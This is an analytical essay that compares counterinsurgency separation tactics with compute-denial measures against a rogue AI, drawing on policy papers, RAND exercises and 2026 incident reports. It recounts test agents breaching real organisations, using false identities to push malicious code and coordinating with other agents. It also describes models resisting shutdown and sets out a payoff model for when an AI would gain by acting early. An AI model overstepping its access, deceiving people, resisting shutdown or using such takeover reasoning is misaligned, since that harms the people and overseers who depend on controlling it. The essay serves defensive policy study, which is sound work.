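Chip tracking is meant to let governments know where the most powerful machines are. Manufacturers and distributors report where they send AI chips, and inspectors visit data centres to check the chips against the register. In a more advanced version, a secure feature in each chip would let authorities confirm its location remotely. If a rogue AI were running in a registered data centre, officials would know which company to call and where to cut the power.

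Barnett and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of the most dangerous AI. They designed most of their measures for a halt agreed between governments. They also rated how ready the technology for each measure is, though they call these ratings preliminary. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" means that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means that no working prototype exists.

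| Measure | Readiness in July 2025 | Use against a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | High | Shows which companies hold large numbers of chips |
| Inspecting data centres | High | Finds chips missing from the register |
| Monitoring or restricting use at data centres | High | Lets officials limit or stop the machines |
| Moving AI chips into a few registered data centres | Medium | Leaves fewer places to search |
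| Protecting model weights | Medium | Makes it harder for a copy to leave the developer |
| Tracking location through the chip itself | Low | Finds smuggled or resold chips |
| Monitoring or restricting home computers | Low | Reaches copies outside data centres |

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also recommends protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and cannot run without. An AI whose weights never left its developer's machines could not run anywhere else, so the developer could switch it off without help from other suppliers.

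A high rating does not mean that any government has adopted the measure. Registering every shipment is technically simple, but it requires legal powers, inspectors and other countries' cooperation. Barnett and colleagues warn that tracking will get harder the longer governments wait.

Location checks have advanced since then. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had built software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. Customers can choose whether to install it, so it is of little use against an owner who wants to hide chips. The low rating for secure tracking in the hardware itself may still be fair in 2026.

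Even a perfect register would show only where a chip is, and officials would still have to find out what was running on it. The low rating for monitoring home computers reflects a more serious weakness, because chip tracking would not cover an AI that could run on them. The largest models need far more memory than a home computer has, but smaller or more efficient ones may not.

### Where compute denial ranks

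Gruetzemacher sorts responses to a loss of control into three classes by the severity of the incident, and puts compute denial in the middle class.

- Class 0 affects no more than a single data centre. The developer isolates the system, increases monitoring or uses another AI against it.
- Class 1 restricts important infrastructure. Authorities shut down groups of computers or whole cloud regions, cut some network connections, disable robots and coordinate with other governments.
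- Class 2 shuts down power and industrial production across wide areas. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for an imminent threat to human control, because the loss of medical care, food and water could affect billions of people.

Gruetzemacher expects a large jump between Class 0 and Class 1, because an AI that had spread beyond one data centre would probably be in many. Shutting down two or three would therefore seldom be enough. Class 1 also assumes that the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach. Gruetzemacher says they must confirm this first, since a sophisticated system might already have moved to consumer machines.

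The right response depends on the kind of incident as well as its severity. Some losses of control would be accidental, as when many AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for these, which act automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. A system that actively resisted control would require deliberate escalation, in which officials keep each restriction in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

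Compute denial would contain such a system but might not destroy it. Dormant copies could survive on machines that nobody had searched and start again when the restrictions ended, much as communist committees in Malaya recovered after the troops left. Gruetzemacher therefore makes "threat neutralization" a separate step before recovery. The surest method would be to replace all the affected computers and network equipment, but Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would accept the cost unless the incident had come close to threatening human survival.

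The classes are a sensible way to keep responses proportionate, but they have not been tested in a real incident, and the framework does not cover detection or verification. That is a large omission, since Class 2 requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants faced this difficulty. Playing senior American officials, they had to interpret a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents before they could recommend a response.

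Gruetzemacher also argues that governments should prepare society to survive the response by making supplies of food, medicine and power more secure. Leaders would then be more willing to order a shutdown, and an AI considering a takeover would have more reason to expect failure.

### The extreme options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, November 2025) examines three global measures that the United States might conceivably take quickly and alone: shutting down the internet, damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space, and releasing specialised AI tools to fight the rogue AI.

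The internet has no off switch. It consists of about 200,000 separately managed networks, and Vermeer considers three ways to disrupt them:

- Backbone companies could stop directing traffic. This would make most of the internet unreachable, but the United States would need control of nearly all the largest companies at once, and most of them are probably based abroad.
- Operators could turn off the directory that converts website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer thinks this may be more feasible. Stored copies would keep much of the directory working for about a day, however, and a capable AI might not need it at all.
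- Governments could physically disconnect exchange points and undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the rest could move to satellites, private cables and smaller exchanges.

Any of these would also disrupt banking, public safety and industrial control systems. None would remove the AI from machines it already occupied, and people would have to organise the search for it without the internet.

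Using nuclear explosions to disable computers looks worse. Vermeer roughly estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong electromagnetic pulse would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would shield many computers, but the pulses could badly damage power grids. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate.

The AI tools are still speculative. One type, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself across computers and use up the processing time that the rogue AI needs. Another would search for the rogue AI and delete it. Both could themselves escape control, and it is uncertain whether either could compete with a sophisticated rogue AI.

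Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against a rogue AI that has spread around the world. Governments would have to coordinate before a crisis, and preventing one is most important.

This conclusion applies to an especially difficult case, in which an AI can survive without human maintainers and has spread, or soon will spread, across the world. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, and says they would probably be better where officials can identify specific targets. The paper's pessimism is therefore a reason to act early, but it is little evidence about whether compute denial would work against an AI that still ran on a few known machines. Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and builds on it, so their assessments are not independent.

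### Whether AI agents can already get resources and help

According to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, an AI would need several separate skills to replicate itself. It would have to obtain its own weights, acquire money or compute, install itself on new machines, and remain on them.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. In AISI's results from the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at obtaining compute and money but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and remain there. Models tested earlier in 2025 had also struggled with customer identity checks, which is modest evidence that such checks help.

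These were simplified tests in controlled environments. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had no evidence that any had tried to replicate spontaneously. But the results are about a year old, and newer models are considerably more capable.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents reached real systems they had no permission to use. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and compromised accounts at other online services. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Those models had been told they had no internet access, so they had some reason to think the targets were part of the exercise. The oldest model continued after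 recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a poor estimate of the risk, because most of the runs may have given the models no opportunity to reach a real system. The agents were also working on tasks testers had set, not trying to establish themselves independently. Still, a plan that relies on suppliers refusing to help is weaker if an AI can take what it needs without asking.

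The best evidence about human helpers comes from AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026). In July the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

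In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source software project. Changes to the project needed a maintainer's approval, so the agent used false identities to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent had also tried to get other people to run harmful code. A member of the public who suspected it opened the code only in a secure, isolated environment. Investigators found no resulting real-world harm.

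Both people were cautious without a government campaign, because they followed ordinary good practice in software, where people expect to receive malicious code from strangers. A freelancer or a warehouse manager has less training in spotting a dangerous request, so one maintainer's refusal is weak evidence of how often other people would refuse. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

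The test conditions also make it hard to generalise from the results. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. Investigators could not tell to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

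Five months earlier, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) had proposed warning signs for incidents like this in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. One is unauthorised resource acquisition, which includes recruiting human assistance. Their scale runs from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental failure of control). The AISI incident is hard to place on it. The incident happened in a test, which suggests level 1, but it combined deception, manipulation and an attempt to recruit help, and having three signs in a single case is among the criteria for level 4.

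The agents had more success with one another than with people. One left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials. Later agents found and used them. Checks on human identity might have blocked some of those accounts, but a campaign asking people not to cooperate would not have affected helpers that were AI agents.

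## Where the comparison between insurgents and AI holds and where it fails

Few writers have compared a rogue AI with guerrillas. On a personal website, Brian Colwell applies theories of asymmetric war, including those of the French counterinsurgency writer David Galula, to a strong AI that seeks popular support for political ends. RAND called its exercise about rogue AI agents "Robot Insurgency", but the report by Smith and colleagues covers cyberattacks and crisis planning, not how governments have fought insurgents.

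Comparisons between AI and other opponents are easier to find. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likens an escaped AI to a rogue state such as North Korea, which has stolen billions of dollars by hacking. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) treats misaligned AI as the kind of threat an organisation faces from its own staff. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which asks whether methods for tracking human hackers could detect an AI outside human control.

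One of those specialists called the comparison with human attackers "more restrictive than helpful". Analysts can guess a lot about a new human group from its budget, politics and fear of prison, but they would know none of this about a rogue AI. Another specialist thought the comparison useful if analysts were clear about which assumptions they kept. These doubts matter less for separation than for detection, because defenders can know that an AI needs electricity without knowing its goals.

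Separation is best suited to insurgencies that resemble Mao's "people's war", in which both sides compete for the population. *The Challenges of Next Gen Insurgency* warns governments against assuming that every insurgency is like this. A rogue AI that supported itself by theft might have more in common with the LRA, which took what it needed by force, than with the Malayan communists.

The table shows where each point about AI comes from. The links to particular campaigns are inferences from the history, not published findings.

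| Feature of a rogue AI | Whom it favours | Source of the point about AI |
|---|---|---|
| It can pass for an ordinary user | The AI | Bollinger and colleagues |
| Willing or deceived people can help it | The AI | Barnett and colleagues |
| It can steal what suppliers refuse to sell | The AI | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
| It can run in countries that do not cooperate | The AI | Gruetzemacher |
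| Few factories make the chips it needs | Defenders | Barnett and colleagues |
| Companies can refuse it service without moving anyone | Defenders | Inference |
| Defenders may be able to study a copy of it | Defenders | Smith and colleagues |
| A stored copy needs no supplies | The AI | Gruetzemacher |
| It can replace deleted copies cheaply | The AI | Inference |
| People may depend on AI too much to cut it off | The AI | Gruetzemacher, Bollinger and colleagues |

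### Hiding among ordinary users

The comparison holds well for the problem of identification. One specialist told Bollinger and colleagues that a sufficiently advanced AI could make itself indistinguishable from legitimate activity. The best signs they found were work far more thorough than a task required and great skill applied to a trivial aim. Constant activity is a weaker sign. One agent was active on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, but a future agent could limit its activity to normal working hours.

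Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cloud company has a million customer accounts, ten of which belong to a rogue AI. A check that catches all ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would flag about 10,000 innocent customers, so only about one in a thousand flagged accounts would be the AI's. If 3 percent of villagers are helping the insurgents, even arresting villagers at random would catch a larger share of guilty people. But a wrongly suspended customer can prove who they are and get the account back, perhaps the same day, while a family whose farm the army has burned can't get it back by proving their innocence.

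Defenders might also have an advantage that no counterinsurgent had, because the developer may still hold a copy of the escaped system. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) recommends studying rogue AI on a machine with no network connection, and some players in RAND's exercise wanted to capture and analyse versions of their opponent. Investigators could learn what to look for from such a copy, unless it behaved differently under test or the escaped version had changed.

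The AI might know its opponents as well as insurgents know theirs. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* points out that developers now train AI on methods for detecting malicious behaviour and on public debates about countering it. Few insurgents could read so much of a government's thinking in advance.

### Helpers, substitutes and refuge

In Malaya, 1.5 percent of the squatters' rice would have fed every insurgent. A rogue AI might need an even smaller share of the world's compute. If the world had 10 million advanced chips and each copy of the AI needed eight (both illustrative figures), a thousand copies would use less than 0.1 percent of the chips. A few careless, sympathetic or deceived suppliers could provide that.

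Imperfect controls could still limit the AI's growth. In 1951 the Malayan communists could feed their existing bands but struggled to build up stores for larger ones. Similarly, an AI might find enough compute to survive but not enough to train a stronger successor. Controls could also give people an excuse not to help. Malayan villagers could cite the searches at their gates when they refused to carry rice to the insurgents, and a freelancer could cite a platform's identity rules when turning down a suspicious client.

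If an AI lost one source of supply, it would probably look for another, as insurgents did. North Korea turned to stealing cryptocurrency after sanctions shut it out of much of the banking system. Insurgents' substitutes were often poor, like the small jungle gardens in Malaya. Stolen compute from a large data centre could be nearly as good as rented compute, but thousands of scattered home computers would be much slower for many tasks.

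The most worrying part of the comparison is foreign refuge. Outside help did more than anything else to keep insurgents going, and an AI could cross a border far more easily than Algerian fighters could cross the Morice Line. Gruetzemacher thinks that if copies of an AI spread across borders, no country could manage a major incident without getting other countries to cooperate or violating their sovereignty. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that rogue AIs could sow discord in non-allied countries, which would presumably make cooperation harder.

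However, Tunisia sheltered the ALN because it supported Algerian independence, and a government would have less reason to shelter an AI that might turn on it. But the government would first have to believe that the AI was the threat. Players in RAND's exercise thought a rogue AI called for rapid cooperation with China, but that an attack by China would be an act of war, so they had to establish who was responsible before they could ask China for help.

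### What defenders can watch, and whom they burden

Rice grows in thousands of villages, and insurgents can plant more. Advanced AI chips, by contrast, have to be made in specialised factories. These factories and large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and power use.

Bollinger and colleagues identify another bottleneck in the few cloud companies that run the most capable models for customers. They call traffic to these companies the most reliable place to detect a rogue agent currently. Monitoring this traffic would work well against an agent that used a model hosted by one of these companies, since the company could then cut it off, but not against an AI that had taken its own weights and was running on other machines. The paper accepts that locally run agents are harder to detect.

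Refusing service also avoids the worst harm of relocation. Most of the civilians who died in the camps of Cuba, South Africa and Kenya died because governments had crowded them together or separated them from their food. Closing a cloud account doesn't force the customer out of their home. This advantage disappears if authorities cut power or networks across whole regions.

As a rough rule for such measures, Gruetzemacher proposes that authorities restrict infrastructure only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the restriction would cause. This is sensible, but hard to apply to an AI that has done little visible damage so far. Officials would have to ask the public to accept definite losses because of a threat that many people might not believe in. Spain's experience in Cuba suggests that a government can weaken its opponent with such measures and still lose the political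 argument.

People may have a more selfish reason to resist. Insurgents depended on villagers for food but seldom provided them with a living, whereas people and AI could come to depend on each other. Bollinger and colleagues found that as AI agents prove useful, the people overseeing them check their work less carefully and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. A company that had reorganised around AI might oppose a shutdown even if its managers had no sympathy for a rogue system.

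### A stored copy does not starve

In Malaya, hunger drove insurgents towards the patrols waiting at the jungle edge. An AI that loses its compute stops running, but a stored copy needs no supplies, so it does not have to expose itself to get them. Because the copy could start running again once authorities relaxed their restrictions, cutting off compute cannot eliminate the AI by itself, however long the restrictions last.

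Attrition is also less useful against an AI. Governments could shrink an insurgency by removing fighters faster than it recruited them, but an AI could replace a deleted copy about as fast as it could transfer a file. The number of copies it could run at once would still depend on compute, so withholding compute could weaken it even if deleting copies did not.

Waiting would have drawbacks for the AI too. A stored copy cannot earn money, recruit helpers or learn. Meanwhile, owners fix the weaknesses in their computers, and developers may build more capable systems that could help find it. An AI that kept even a few machines running would be better off, because it might be able to improve while it waited.

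*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an exercise in Washington in which the players unplugged AI servers around the world, but took a few months to do it properly. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely agreed that it would eventually outmanoeuvre everyone else. They had also shut down the other AI systems that might have competed with it. The result is weak evidence of what would happen, because it reflects the participants' judgement about an imagined superintelligence. But the exercise does show that shutting down every AI could deprive the defenders of useful help.

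### Controls before there is a revolt

Briggs wrote his plan almost two years after the Emergency began in Malaya. Weyler and Kitchener also turned to separation during wars already under way. In each case the insurgents had revealed themselves by attacking. A patient AI might hold off attacking until it no longer needed to hide.

*More thoughts on the human AGI war* expects an AI to move slowly and secretly, without causing general alarm, and argues that people should use the time before an open conflict to prepare. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also suggests that a struggle with rogue AIs might be long, because gaining power takes time. A slow struggle would give defenders time to respond if they noticed it had started.

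Defenders might get some warning from less careful systems. The agents that broke into real organisations in 2026 did not wait for a better moment, although they were not planning a revolt. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method from intelligence agencies to separate possible signs of a loss of control from documented cases. A record of both would be useful, but it would mostly contain systems that had failed to hide their behaviour. A year with few incidents would therefore be poor evidence that no system was waiting for a chance to act.

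This is the main argument for standing controls, which operate before anyone has detected a rogue AI. Barnett and colleagues argue that governments must build the necessary systems in advance, and that regulating dangerous AI after its release would require far more intrusive measures. Somani and colleagues want developers to prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. Preparation could help even if no AI escaped. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* notes that defences strong enough to stop a hostile superintelligence would also stop people from using one to do harm.

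The objection to these controls is that governments could misuse them, and that they would burden everyone in the meantime. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand government authority over AI. The possible measures they list include tracking where important researchers are and whom they work for, monitoring researchers' computers and limiting sales of personal computers, though they hope ordinary computers could be exempt. Players in two runs of RAND's exercise raised concerns about security and civil rights when they discussed building shutdown switches into many products.

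Emergency powers can outlive an emergency, as they did in Malaya. The Internal Security Act of 1960 preserved detention without trial. In 1987 the government used it to arrest opposition politicians and activists, and parliament did not repeal it until 2012.

The objection is much stronger against some controls than others. A switch that lets officials disconnect a large data centre imposes little burden while nobody uses it, and directly affects few companies. Identity checks on every cloud customer are a small daily burden, and monitoring home computers would let the state see into people's private lives. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could introduce automatic circuit breakers now with fairly little political difficulty. But the least intrusive controls mostly cover large data centres, which a rogue AI might already have left.

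### Could pressure make an AI more dangerous?

Insurgents reacted to separation by trying to depend less on civilians. The Malayan communists cleared land for gardens and moved deeper into the jungle. A rogue AI might similarly try to become self-sufficient sooner. *A grim stealth takeoff scenario* (2025) argues this directly. Once people start debating whether to shut down the internet, its superintelligence looks for ways to build parallel networks and to pay, blackmail or neutralise particular people so that nobody can switch it off.

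Pressure would speed up an AI's move to self-sufficiency only if the AI learned of the controls early enough to respond and had been moving more slowly than it could. It could plausibly learn of them in time if governments debate them in public. But an AI that already wanted to be independent of people would have reason to hurry even without a threat, so pressure would add little.

The AI would also need the means to respond after the controls took effect. Power stations, robots and chip factories require money, labour and compute, which separation withholds. The Malayan insurgents had a strong reason to farm because they were hungry, but they lacked enough hidden land. The danger is therefore greatest when governments announce controls long before they can enforce them, because the AI then has a reason to hurry and the means to act.

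Pressure could also make an AI act earlier. Gruetzemacher suggests that a system that expects its developer to replace it soon may take significant risks. A simple model shows when that would make sense. Let a be the AI's chance of success if it acts now, b its chance if it waits, and q the chance that people stop or replace it while it is waiting. If it cares only about success, it should act now when:

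a > (1 − q) × b

If a is 5 percent and b is 40 percent, the AI should wait unless q is above 87.5 percent. If controls on chip production reduce b to 10 percent, it should act now if q is above 50 percent. If better security at data centres also reduces a to 1 percent, that threshold rises to 90 percent. So controls that worsen only the AI's long-term prospects make early action more attractive, and controls that make an immediate attempt harder make it less attractive.

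Early action by insurgents can help the government when it fails and does limited damage. Briggs wanted hungry insurgents to come out and attack, and France's border fence pushed the FLN into crossings in which it lost thousands of men. A failed attempt by an AI might do much more damage. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a scenario in which rogue AIs threaten to release biological weapons if people move against them.

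*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* argues that defenders probably couldn't deter such an attempt, because an uncontrolled AI may not respond to threats of punishment as a government would. Gruetzemacher thinks strong preparations could deter it. Both could be right, since an AI indifferent to punishment could still decide not to try something that will probably fail.

The model also assumes that the AI gains nothing by giving up. In Uganda, LRA fighters who wanted to surrender stayed in the bush because they thought the army would shoot them. An AI that expected to be deleted whatever it did would likewise have little to lose. If it cared about surviving and believed a promise to store it instead, it would have less reason to gamble, but defenders might struggle to convince it that they would keep the promise.

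There is little evidence on how real systems would behave under this kind of pressure. Gruetzemacher cites experiments in which models resisted being shut down, so some systems may react to a threat. But obstructing a shutdown command is far easier than building an independent supply of power and chips.
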